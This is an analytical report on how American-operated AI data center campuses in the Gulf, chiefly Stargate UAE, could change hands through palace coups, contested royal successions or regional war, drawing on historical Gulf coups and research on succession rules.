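# Coups, successions and regional war as ways a foreign-operated AI data center could change hands

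## What a foreign-operated AI campus is and what it means for one to change hands

An AI campus is a site with one or more large data centers built to train or run AI models, with its own power and cooling. Builders measure its size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), because power limits how many chips it can run. Since 2025, American companies have been helping to build very large campuses in the Arab monarchies of the Persian Gulf. The largest is under construction in Abu Dhabi, the capital emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

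The host state is the country where a campus stands. The operator is the company whose staff and software run the data center day to day, and it may own neither the building nor the chips. A foreign operator could lose control if the host's ruler falls, a neighbor invades, or the government decides in an emergency that it needs the machines itself. A change of control is an event after which someone other than the agreed operator decides who enters the site, what runs on it, or whether it runs. No Gulf campus is old enough to have a track record, so most of the evidence comes from older foreign-run installations, such as military bases, listening posts and telephone networks, and from the war of 2026, in which Iran struck data centers.

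### Stargate UAE

President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described a 10-square-mile, 5 GW site that the Emirati AI company G42 would build and several American companies would help operate. The plan reserves the computing capacity for American "hyperscalers" (the handful of companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that run the largest cloud services) and for approved cloud providers.

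Stargate UAE is the first part of that campus, a 1 GW cluster whose first stage is 200 MW. The names are easy to mix up, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out, and reports of the price also differ. The UAE's AI minister spoke of more than $30 billion for the 5 GW project, according to Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*. Reuters, in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, reported a price of $30 billion for the 1 GW cluster alone. The two figures can hardly both be full prices. Nothing beyond the first 200 MW has a confirmed completion date, according to G42 in Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE*, and Emirati officials will now probably spread the rest of the campus over several sites because of the Iranian attacks.

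G42 pays for the buildings and builds the cluster through Khazna Data Centers, a company it owns, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. The American operators' landlord is therefore G42, which is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of the ruling family who is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

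OpenAI and Oracle, the American software and cloud company, are to operate the cluster. According to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on mohamedbinzayed.ae, the UAE president's website, Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, which are racks of its advanced AI chips, and Cisco supplies network connections and security. Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE* calls SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, a "strategic partner", a vague phrase that suggests money more than a presence on the site. Who owns the land and the chips does not appear to be public. This matters because an army or a government could truck away the chips more easily than any other part of the site.

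The host state supplies the electricity. According to The National, state-backed utilities are building a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centers, and a solar and battery project that should deliver another gigawatt around the clock from 2027. These add to the Barakah nuclear plant and the existing gas stations. Running at full load all year, Stargate's first gigawatt would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, almost three times the roughly 3 terawatt-hours that all Emirati data centers used in 2025. Backup generators can carry a site through an outage, but a cluster of this size needs the utilities to keep running, so whoever controls them can shut it down without access to the servers.

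As of early December 2026, none of the partners appears to have announced that the first phase was live. In December 2025 the project's target was the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country and that the 200 MW would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). A month later officials were promising 500 MW by the end of the year, which doesn't match any of the other figures (Zawya, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). On October 27 The National still called it unclear how far the first phase had got.

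OpenAI's models already run on chips inside the UAE. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reports that a government pilot uses the models to check food imports against regulations, but the chips are in unnamed "UAE data centres", which may not include Stargate. On this evidence, Stargate UAE is still under construction. Anyone who seized it today would get buildings and perhaps some chips. A seizure in later years could yield a working cluster with valuable models on it.

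### Other ways of dividing the work

Amazon's position in the Gulf is simpler. Its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services, has one cloud region (a group of data centers that together serve one area) in the UAE and another in Bahrain. Amazon runs both itself and sells the capacity to customers. Reuters describes the sites that Iran damaged in March 2026 as Amazon's and names no local partner. Whatever the terms of Amazon's leases, no Emirati or Bahraini company holds a position like G42's at Stargate, so no one local has an existing claim to take over.

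Saudi Arabia, by contrast, intends a state-owned company to both own and operate its data centers. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman set up that company, Humain, in May 2025 with backing from the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) describes Humain's plan to scale its own data centers to the gigawatt level. The foreign share is mostly in the chips. The US government approved up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips each for Humain and G42, according to the business news service EnterpriseAM, and it can revoke Humain's license. A new Saudi ruler would inherit Humain's machines without having to seize them from anyone.

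Some data centers mix these arrangements. The Dubai telecom company du is developing a large one with Microsoft as its main tenant, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). A local company would run the building and an American one the machines, roughly as at Stargate, except that the landlord would not be the ruling family's security chief.

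### Who operates data centers outside the United States

Foreign operation is common well beyond the Gulf. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how common, using a list of 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. The team searched for projects in 193 countries, first by putting one standard question per country to an AI search tool, then by hand where that gave no clear result, and reviewed every entry themselves. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. Chip counts are public for few projects, so they used reported investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

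American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the shares were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of projects, with 5% of the value, and operators from the host country ran 10%, with 11% of the value. So American operators tend to run the large, expensive sites, which are also the ones someone might want to take over.

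The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment value, partly because planned projects often have not named one. If only the value with a known operator counts, the American share rises to about 75%. China probably underreports. The data also stop before anyone had announced Stargate UAE or Humain.

Richardson and colleagues focused mainly on legal authority, which a state can claim over a data center because it is on the state's territory or because the company running it is one of the state's nationals. They took an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States and added the 48% of the remainder that is American-operated (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). By this calculation, the United States might have some legal authority over roughly 76% of global capacity. They distinguish such a claim from control, which depends on enforcement power,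 the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

The two parts of that sum behave very differently in a crisis. An American court can give Oracle orders about a machine in Virginia and about one in Abu Dhabi, but Oracle can carry out the Abu Dhabi order only while its staff can enter the site or log in. After a change of control they can do neither, so about 22 of the 76 percentage points depend on control not changing.

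### Possession, title and operation

It helps to keep apart three things that the word "control" runs together.

Physical possession means controlling the site, including its guards, gate, power line and cables. Legal title is ownership that a court would recognize, and different parties may own the land, the data halls and the chips at one site. Day-to-day operation means running the machines, which takes passwords, software, spare parts and people who know the system, some of whom may be in another country.

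Any of these can change hands without the others. Soldiers can occupy a campus overnight and still lack the passwords to its systems. A decree can transfer title while the same engineers keep running the site. An operator can withdraw its staff and lock the systems, leaving the owner with hardware it can't use. In a peaceful example, Estonia keeps copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data center that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval, according to EnterpriseAM. The data stays under Estonian rules, but Luxembourg controls the land and the police, so the arrangement works because Luxembourg chooses to honor it. An American operator in Abu Dhabi relies on a similar choice by a government that has much more at stake in the building.

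The Emirati authorities seem aware of the distinction. Their head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, wants data centers secured as "sovereign assets", with protection that extends to every vendor with remote access to their systems, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). To the host, a foreign operator's remote login is a security weakness, but it may be the operator's only way to shut the site down after losing physical control of it.

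Jesse Marks, a consultant, argued in an interview with EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. That is a fair description of an operator with full access to the machines. It is much less obviously true of someone who only has physical possession of them, because a person who carries off a rack still has to find a way to read what is on it.

### Six outcomes

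With possession, title and operation kept apart, the possible fates of a campus after a political shock come down to six.

| Outcome | Possession | Title | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity under a new ruler | Host state, with new people giving the orders | Unchanged | Agreed operator stays |
| Requisition | Host government | May stay with the owner or pass to the state, usually with compensation owed | Government decides what runs |
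| Capture by a foreign army | Invader | Old owners keep a claim they cannot enforce | Invader, if it can find staff and passwords |
| Divided control | Rival authorities hold the site, the grid or the cables | Disputed, or unchanged on paper | Operator must satisfy more than one master |
| Abandonment | Host state, or whoever arrives next | Unchanged at first | None, because the operator has left |
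| Destruction | Usually unchanged | Unchanged, though in damaged property | Stops where the damage is |

Requisition means the compulsory taking or use of property by a government for a public emergency, usually with compensation owed. It needs the least violence of these outcomes, and a government can do it without any change of ruler. The list includes continuity, which is not a change of control, because a ruler can fall while foreign contracts stay in force. The boundaries between outcomes are somewhat blurred. For example, an abandoned campus becomes a captured or requisitioned one once someone else starts it up.

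Destroying a data center is different from seizing it, as the Amazon case shows. Iran's attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In September, Amazon said it could not restore access to resources and data that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones (separate parts of a cloud region), according to EnterpriseAM. Those customers' loss was as complete as if the data had been stolen, but Iran gained no chips, files or computing time, and Amazon still decided what to repair. Destruction may be enough for an attacker who wants to deny a campus to the Americans, but one who wants to use the campus has to leave it standing and keep the electricity on.

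### Triggers, warning time and base rates

A trigger is the political or military event that starts a change of control. Possible triggers for a Gulf campus are a palace coup, a contested succession, a revolution, invasion by a neighbor, war with Iran, civil conflict, a quarrel between Gulf states, and a crisis between the United States and China that forces the host to pick a side. In a palace coup, members of the ruler's own family or court remove him or his named heir but leave the monarchy in place. Each trigger could have more than one outcome. A palace coup might end in continuity or requisition. A war might end with the campus destroyed or abandoned, or with the host government deciding it needs the machines for its own defense.

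Coups, successions and regional wars can be compared on two measures. The first is warning time, the interval between the first sign on which an operator could reasonably have acted and the loss of control. "Reasonably" excludes signs that seem important only in hindsight. After any coup, somebody can find a rumor from the year before, but a company that evacuated at every rumor could not keep a data center running in the region. How much warning an operator needs depends on what it wants to do. Wiping the models from a cluster should take far less time than shipping the chips out of the country.

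A base rate is how often an event has happened per state per year in a stated group of states and years. As an invented example, suppose six monarchies had three palace coups in total over fifty years. That is three coups in 300 state-years, or 1% a year for each state. If that rate held steady, a given state would have a little under a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one coup during a ten-year lease.

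The hard part of calculating a base rate is choosing which countries and years to count. Adding the region's republics, or starting the count twenty years later, could change the rate severalfold, and with only three events, a single disputed case changes it by a third. The risk to the campus is the base rate of a trigger multiplied by the chance that the trigger would take the site away from its operator. For a palace coup, that chance could be very small if the new ruler wants the same American partners as the old one.

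## Palace coups in the Gulf and what happened to foreign partners: Qatar 1995 and others

Since the 1960s, ruling families in the Gulf have removed several of their own rulers in countries where foreign companies were already producing oil. In the best-documented case, Qatar's Crown Prince Hamad bin Khalifa Al Thani deposed his father, Emir Khalifa bin Hamad, on June 27, 1995, while the emir was abroad. Foreign gas companies kept their contracts, and the American military presence grew. How much this should reassure the operator of an AI campus depends on why these partnerships survived the coup.

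### Qatar, 1995–96

By 1995 Hamad had been running much of the government for years. Roberts's *The Emir Who Refused To Hide* calls him the de facto ruler from 1988. Patrick Theros, who became American ambassador in November 1995, dated the handover to 1992 in an oral history for ADST, which interviews retired American diplomats. In his account, Hamad's father, Khalifa, put him in charge and left for a long stay in Cannes. Hamad had no authority to dismiss Khalifa's associates, so he gave their work to younger people, and the associates lost the money they had been skimming from government contracts. They appealed to Khalifa, who came home and demanded that Hamad give them back their old positions. Hamad refused, they had a shouting match, and Khalifa went abroad again.

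The takeover required little more than a family meeting and a short television address. The ruling family and the consultative council endorsed Hamad within hours, according to MEED, a Middle Eastern business magazine. He immediately sent two ministers to Jeddah to see King Fahd, and Saudi Arabia recognized him the next day (MEED's *An ambitious emir takes the helm*). The other Gulf Arab states, the United States and Britain also backed him within a day (The Independent's *Gulf Arabs welcome Qatar's new Emir* (1995)). The US paperwork took longer. Theros, the new US ambassador, set off in November with letters of accreditation addressed to Khalifa, the deposed emir, and claimed to have a "diplomatic flu" in Doha until the corrected letters arrived.

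From Geneva, Khalifa declared that he was still the legitimate emir and would return no matter what, according to Deseret News' *Prince deposes father in Qatar palace coup*. Theros recalled that Khalifa had kept the state's funds in personal accounts, so Qatar's foreign reserves dropped to zero when he left. In January 1996, Hamad's foreign minister admitted that there was cash in the former emir's name but denied that this would delay the gas projects (MEED's *Khalifa will never be ruler again*). By August, Qatar's lawyers were pursuing about $8 billion through legal action in eight countries, according to MEES's *Former Emir Of Qatar Has Assets Of Over $8Bn* (1996). Father and son eventually settled, and Khalifa returned to Qatar in 2004.

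The neighbors' recognition of Hamad was less firm than it had looked. At the end of December 1995, six months after the coup, Bahrain, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE gave Khalifa official receptions. A plot to restore him by force followed. By Theros's account, a former interior minister planned to arm six or seven hundred Bedouin from a tribe near the Saudi border. They would seize the radio station and kill Hamad, two of his brothers and the foreign minister, and Khalifa would then fly in. The planners assumed that other Qataris would treat it as a family quarrel and stay out. The plot collapsed after one of the Bedouin sold the secret to Hamad.

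University of Central Arkansas' *Qatar (1971-present)* dates the attempt to February 20, 1996. Other accounts say February 14, but Theros remembers it as the last day of Ramadan, which fits the later date. Al Bawaba's *Qatari Court Sentences Coup Suspects to Death* reports that an appeals court later sentenced 19 people to death, including a cousin of the emir, and that witnesses at the trial blamed Bahrain. Theros also suspected Saudi Arabia and the UAE of giving some support, though he would not say how much.

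### The gas contracts and the American military

Most of the important deals predated the coup. Kenton Keith, the American ambassador from 1992 to 1995, recalled in ADST's *Guns, Oil, Education* (2017) that the American company Mobil had its own gas agreement with Qatar by 1994, and that Occidental then won a large offshore oil contract. Hamad had been the main promoter of Qatargas, Qatar's first project to export liquefied natural gas, so when he took power he was keeping agreements he had helped to make.

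The coup does not seem to have interrupted oil production. A bibliography in Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Qatar* (1997) includes a trade-press headline from June 28, 1995, reporting that output was intact. According to MEED's *Creating facts worthy of fiction* (1996), a group led by the Industrial Bank of Japan signed commitment letters in March 1996, about a month after the failed counter-coup, to finance up to 75% of a $1 billion plant for Rasgas, the second export project. Qatar's first cargo of liquefied gas left in December 1996. No foreign gas company appears to have lost a contract because of the coup.

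Theros recalled that the French company Total had earlier given up part of its share in Qatargas to make room for Mobil. The Qataris doubted Total's ability to develop the field and wanted closer relations with the United States. A foreign partner's position can therefore weaken without a coup, because the host prefers another great power.

The military relationship followed a similar course. Qatar signed a defense agreement with the United States in 1992, under Khalifa. Keith asked soon after whether the Americans could also store equipment in the country, and the government agreed at once, provided that it cost Qatar nothing. The resulting warehouse site had about 250 permanent staff. As emir, Hamad wanted a larger American presence. According to Roberts, he spent $1 billion on an air base far larger than his own air force needed. The United States moved its regional air operations center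 there from Saudi Arabia in 2003. Hamad also asked Theros at every meeting how many American citizens were living in Qatar. The number rose from about two thousand to five thousand in three years, but he was disappointed that it was not rising faster.

He had good reason to want them. After the February plot, Theros urged Washington to show its support, and within about a day the State Department told the Gulf states not to interfere in other countries' affairs. Theros thought the message got out only because the Saudi ambassador in Washington, the one person who could have stopped it, was away skiing.

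### Five other takeovers

Abu Dhabi's own precedent is the coup of August 6, 1966, when Zayed, the father of the present ruler, took power from his brother, Sheikh Shakhbut, with British support, as The National recounts. In 1965, Shakhbut had signed a new concession with the Abu Dhabi Petroleum Company, a Western consortium, on 50/50 terms, according to a file description in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Oil* (1965). *1966 Dhabyani coup d'état*, an online encyclopedia article, describes an earlier British plan that was never carried out. Troops would have escorted Zayed into the capital while the Royal Navy intercepted Shakhbut on a yachting trip with Prince Rainier of Monaco, but officials worried about defending this in the House of Commons.

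| Case | Method | Foreign recognition | Main foreign concession or base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, November 1964 | Senior princes and clerics replaced King Saud with his brother Faisal, who already headed the government | No real gap, since foreign governments already dealt with Faisal | Aramco, the American-owned oil company, kept its concession; the state bought it out between 1973 and 1980 |
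| Abu Dhabi, August 1966 | Ruling family and British officials replaced Shakhbut with Zayed | Immediate from Britain, which ran the emirate's foreign relations | Western companies kept the onshore concession; the state took 60% in the 1970s, and they held the rest until it expired in 2014 |
| Oman, July 1970 | Qaboos overthrew his father, Sultan Said, in an armed palace takeover with British help | Britain within about a week | The Shell-led oil company went on operating, with the state taking 60% in 1974; British air bases stayed until 1977 |
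| Qatar, February 1972 | Khalifa, then prime minister, took power from his cousin Ahmad, who was in Iran | Quick; no major government held out | Western oil companies stayed until the state finished buying them out in 1977 |
| Sharjah, June 1987 (failed) | Abdulaziz announced the abdication of his brother Sultan, who was in Britain | None that lasted: Dubai backed Sultan, and the UAE's rulers restored him within about a week | The American company Amoco went on producing gas |

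No new ruler in these cases expelled the main foreign company. The oil companies lost most of their ownership during the 1970s, when governments across the region used the bargaining power that high oil prices gave them. Kuwait bought out its foreign companies in 1975 without a coup. A contract can survive a coup and still end ten years later, once the host needs the partner less.

### Saudi Arabia in 2017

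In June 2017 King Salman replaced his nephew, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Nayef, with his son, Mohammed bin Salman. This counts as a palace coup, although the king ordered it. Bin Nayef had been Washington's closest Saudi partner in counterterrorism, and the CIA director had given him a medal four months earlier. His removal did no obvious harm to American companies or arms contracts. The Trump administration dealt with the new crown prince, whom it already knew.

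That November the authorities detained several hundred princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The government called this a campaign against corruption, but it also removed possible rivals, such as the prince who commanded the National Guard. In January 2018 the attorney general valued the settlements at more than 400 billion riyals (over $100 billion) in property, shares and cash. Nobody outside the government could check the figure, and the detainees had little chance to contest the settlements they signed.

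Saudi owners bore the losses, and there was no general seizure of foreign companies' assets. The state took a stake of more than a third in Saudi Binladin Group, the country's best-known construction company, and appointed its own managers. A foreign contractor working with the group kept its contract but had to deal with the new managers.

The hotel was a partial exception. Marriott, the American company that managed it, had to cancel guests' bookings and said it was operating under the direction of the local authorities. For about three months the Saudi government decided who entered the building, and then Marriott reopened it to the public. Control had in effect changed hands temporarily, which required no new owner or dispute with the foreign operator.

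If a rival in the ruling family took G42 from Sheikh Tahnoon, OpenAI and Oracle might be running the same Stargate UAE machines under a new landlord the next day, much as the Binladin group's foreign partners found themselves dealing with new counterparts. Whether control of the data center had changed would depend on what the new landlord did with the guards and the access list.

### Why new rulers keep foreign contracts, and what could stop them

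The usual explanation for this pattern is that a man who has just deposed a relative needs foreign governments to deal with him instead of the relative, and needs money from abroad to pay soldiers, officials and his own family. Breaking a contract with a powerful country's company would put both at risk. Theros similarly thought that once an investment as large as Mobil's was in place, a new government would have as much to lose as the company from changing the terms radically. He was not neutral, since his job had been to bring American companies into Qatar, but the lenders acted as if they agreed with him.

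Abdulrahman Al-Rashed, a Saudi commentator hostile to Hamad, claims that the Gulf states could have undone the Qatari coup in a day by recognizing Hamad's father, Khalifa, as the lawful ruler and entering Doha with him. The claim is untested, and the later plot to restore Khalifa failed. Sharjah gives the claim some support, since the other emirates' refusal to accept Abdulaziz reversed his takeover there. But Sharjah belongs to a federation whose rulers had a council in which to settle the matter, so their refusal was much easier to enforce than it would have been against an independent state.

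Qatar's need for money was unusually strong. Khalifa had the reserves, and the gas plants would not earn much for several years. According to MEED, the country had raised about $4 billion in project finance over the two years before the coup, equal to almost 70% of its annual output. Hamad could hardly have built the plants if he had frightened his foreign lenders. A new ruler in Abu Dhabi would inherit sovereign wealth funds worth well over a trillion dollars and could do without the income from a data center. But he would depend on the Americans for things such as new chips, export licenses, and the staff and software that keep a cluster useful. This gives the operator some leverage, though more over the next shipment than over machines already installed.

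A bigger problem with the inference is that none of the new rulers had an obvious reason to want the foreign partner gone. In Saudi Arabia in 1964 and in Qatar in 1972 and 1995, the winner was already running the government and had dealt with the foreign companies for years. In Abu Dhabi and Oman, Britain helped to install the new ruler, and British companies held shares in the oil concessions. The cases are therefore just as consistent with the simpler explanation that new rulers keep partners they already like, and they provide little evidence about what a hostile ruler would do.

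Such hostility would be most likely if the foreign company had become identified with the losing branch of the family. In Qatar, the people who suffered were those associated with Khalifa. The only senior minister to lose his post in the first reshuffle was a close associate of his, and Al-Rashed says that Hamad later expelled 5,000 members of the Al-Murrah tribe because some of them had not supported the coup. Foreign companies escaped this because none of the large ones had sided with Khalifa. Theros recalled that a Texas oil man asked the State Department to have the United States restore Khalifa in return for oil concessions, and officials told him this was illegal. If Mobil had made that offer and Hamad had learned of it, Mobil's contract would have been in danger.

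Stargate's American partners are more exposed to this than Mobil was, because their landlord answers to one of the president's brothers. An oil company's contract was with the state, which whoever won would control. A rival who had removed Sheikh Tahnoon might see the campus as part of Tahnoon's network and wonder which of its staff were still loyal to Tahnoon. The rival could replace G42's managers and leave the Americans alone, much as the Saudi government did with its businessmen's companies. He would have less reason to leave the Americans alone if they had helped Tahnoon during the struggle, for example by letting Tahnoon's people keep their access to the systems.

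Washington could also remove a new ruler's incentive to honor American contracts by recognizing his rival. In 1995 the United States accepted Hamad within a day, so he gained by keeping American companies satisfied. If two princes claimed Abu Dhabi and Washington recognized the one who did not hold the city, the prince who held it would get nothing for honoring an American contract. His soldiers could seize an American-run campus, and he could offer to return it in exchange for recognition.

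## Who would rule next in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, and how a transfer could be contested

Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia each have a named heir. Abu Dhabi's is Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the president's eldest son. Saudi Arabia's is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who already runs the government for his father, King Salman. Rival princes would claim power only if the planned succession failed, which could happen if the heir died, relatives refused to accept him, or someone refused to give up a powerful post. The last of these could affect Stargate UAE because Khaled's uncle, Sheikh Tahnoon, controls its landlord.

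### Two successions in the UAE

The president of the UAE is also the ruler of Abu Dhabi, and the two positions are passed on differently. The ruler heads the Al Nahyan family, which decides who succeeds him. Abu Dhabi appears to have no published law fixing the order of succession, so the ruler names a crown prince after consulting his senior relatives. The Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates, elects one of its members as president for a five-year term. Important decisions need five of the seven votes, including Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's. The council has always chosen the ruler of Abu Dhabi, but the constitution does not require this.

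Abu Dhabi's last transfer of power took two days. Sheikh Khalifa died on May 13, 2022, and his half-brother Mohamed, crown prince since 2004, became ruler. The Supreme Council elected Mohamed president of the UAE the next day. He had run the country since Khalifa's stroke in 2014, so little changed in practice.

Mohamed took ten months to choose his own heir. He had succeeded his brother, and several of his younger brothers were experienced and powerful enough to expect to succeed him. On March 29, 2023, he named his son Khaled crown prince of Abu Dhabi. He also made two of his brothers, Tahnoon and Hazza, deputy rulers of the emirate, and a third, Mansour, became a vice president of the federation alongside the ruler of Dubai. The appointments look like a bargain in which the son got the succession and the brothers got high office, though nobody outside the family knows what they agreed.

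### Sheikh Tahnoon's position

Khaled is ahead of Tahnoon in the succession but ranks below him on Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which oversees the campus and sets the emirate's policy on AI projects and investment. Tahnoon chairs the council and Khaled is his vice-chairman, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council meets to review AI* (2026). The council reviewed progress on the UAE-US campus at its October 6 meeting. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, is also a member, according to state news agency WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed preside una reunión del Consejo de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Tahnoon was still national security adviser a month after that meeting, when he met his British counterpart, according to Al-Ittihad's *طحنون بن زايد يلتقي مستشار الأمن القومي البريطاني* (2026).

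OpenAI and Oracle's landlord, Tahnoon, therefore also oversees AI policy and national security. While he is in favor, he can probably settle problems with permits, power or visas himself. But if the companies had a dispute with him, they could not easily turn to the government or the police, as tenants usually can, because he has great influence over both. If he fell from power, they would lose their main contact in all of these areas at once.

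It is also unclear which assets Tahnoon would keep if he left office. He oversees about $1.5 trillion, according to Antena 3's *Povestea de film a lui Sheikh Tahnoon, șeful spionilor din Emirate*, which summarizes a profile in The Guardian. His private wealth, the family's property and state funds are often hard to tell apart, according to *KO JE MISTERIOZNI ŠEIK IZ SENKE?* in the Serbian tabloid Kurir. A new ruler could replace the head of a state fund by decree, but if Tahnoon claimed shares in G42 as his own, both he and the ruler could have a plausible claim to them.

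Tahnoon's titles would give him limited protection. In Saudi Arabia, titles count for less than age, closeness to power and the ability to deliver favors, according to a 2015 Carnegie Endowment analysis. It predicted that Mohammed bin Salman, then only deputy crown prince, would lose much of his power when his father died unless he became crown prince first. Tahnoon's influence likewise depends on his brother's trust, and he would need to win his nephew's.

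### The Saudi rules and the missing heir

Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of 1992 reserves the throne for the sons and grandsons of the founding king, Abdulaziz. It originally let the king choose and dismiss the crown prince on his own. In 2006 King Abdullah created the Allegiance Council, which has a seat for each branch of the family descended from one of the founder's sons. A new king proposes up to three candidates for crown prince. The council can reject them and nominate its own candidate, and if the king refuses that candidate, the members vote between his choice and theirs.

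King Salman has had little trouble getting the heirs he wanted. He named his half-brother Muqrin heir in January 2015, replaced him with a nephew that April, and replaced the nephew with Mohammed bin Salman in 2017 (Steinberg 2026, *A Fourth Saudi State*).

Under a 2017 amendment to Saudi Arabia's Basic Law, the king and the crown prince may not come from the same branch of the family once the throne passes to the founder's grandsons. As king, Mohammed bin Salman could not name his own son or his brother Khalid, the defense minister, as crown prince. But he could amend the law again by royal order, as his father did.

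Saudi Arabia has had no deputy crown prince since 2017. England (2025), in *Rumours swirl over Saudi succession*, thought Mohammed bin Salman seemed certain to become king but reported doubt about who would then become his heir. The choice of that heir still appears to be open. King Salman, who turns 91 at the end of December, was still on the throne in mid-November 2026, when he appointed a new commander of the joint forces (Akhbaar24's *تكليف الرويلي بقيادة القوات المشتركة.. والسلمان مستشارًا لوزير الدفاع* (2026)).

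The crown prince has meanwhile taken most of the important offices. He has been prime minister since September 2022, according to The National's *Saudi King reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026). He also heads the councils that direct economic and security policy, and he and a few associates control the Public Investment Fund, which backs Humain. According to Steinberg, the crown prince became defense minister in January 2015 and gained control of the Interior Ministry and the National Guard in 2017, so since then no rival prince has had the troops to stage a coup.

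The researcher Hossain argues in *মোহাম্মদ বিন সালমানের সময় কি ফুরিয়ে আসছে* that Houthi attacks from Yemen have exposed Mohammed bin Salman's failure to protect the kingdom and that he should hand over power. Failure in war could well cost him support in the royal family. But Hossain infers weakness mainly from failed policies. Steinberg's account of who commands the troops is better evidence about whether anyone could remove him.

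### Do fixed rules of succession prevent coups?

When a ruler has no heir, his supporters have a reason to prepare for a fight after his death, but an heir would gain by removing him. Primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, should ease both problems, because everyone knows who comes next and a son is usually young enough to wait.

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if rivals at home murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war.

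| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election by the elite | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

After controlling for changes over time, a monarch under primogeniture had a 75% lower risk of being deposed at any given point in his reign than an elected monarch. After also controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, the risk was 63% lower.

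Only kings who were already strong may have been able to impose primogeniture, so Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within the same state. This comparison in effect relies on the 12 states that changed their succession rule. The risk was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. When brothers inherited, the risk was about two and a half times as high as under election.

They also looked at nine modern monarchies, including Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, with 44 rulers in all. No ruler had been deposed in the three that practiced primogeniture (Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco), while at least one had been deposed in each of the other six. The pattern fits the European results, but three countries are too few to separate the effect of primogeniture from everything else about them.

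These findings apply only partly to the Gulf. Neither Abu Dhabi nor Saudi Arabia has a fixed rule of succession, and a chosen heir can lose his place, as two Saudi crown princes did between 2015 and 2017. But choosing Khaled probably made Abu Dhabi's present ruler safer from his own heir. Khaled is about 21 years younger than his father, close to the average gap under primogeniture, whereas Tahnoon is only about eight years younger than the ruler.

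Primogeniture may have done less to make the handover itself safe, when older uncles must accept a nephew. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a succession law only if at least one successor had come to power under it and lasted a year. That excluded laws that failed at the first attempt, so primogeniture may look safer than it is for a family trying it for the first time. In Abu Dhabi, Khalifa inherited peacefully from his father in 2004, but he had no uncles who controlled the security services and a large share of the emirate's wealth.

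*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, which covers 28 states over 800 years, found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, though less so under primogeniture. It relied on the natural deaths of monarchs, whose timing rivals did not choose.

The evidence on large ruling families is mixed. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that male relatives protected European monarchs mainly against challengers from outside the family. Wang (2018), by contrast, found that a steady supply of male heirs reduced palace coups in imperial China. A Gulf ruler's brothers and cousins probably make a takeover by generals less likely, but they may do little to protect him from one another.

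### A contested transfer in Abu Dhabi

If the president died suddenly, some of his brothers could refuse to accept Khaled as his successor, though there is no public sign that Tahnoon or any other brother plans to. The family would most likely settle such a dispute in private. If it did not, the Supreme Council would struggle to elect a president, because a valid vote needs Abu Dhabi's consent and two men would claim the right to give it. The other rulers would in effect choose between them by deciding whom to admit to the meeting. The Council restored the ruler of Sharjah in 1987, but Abu Dhabi is far richer and stronger than Sharjah and would be much harder to overrule.

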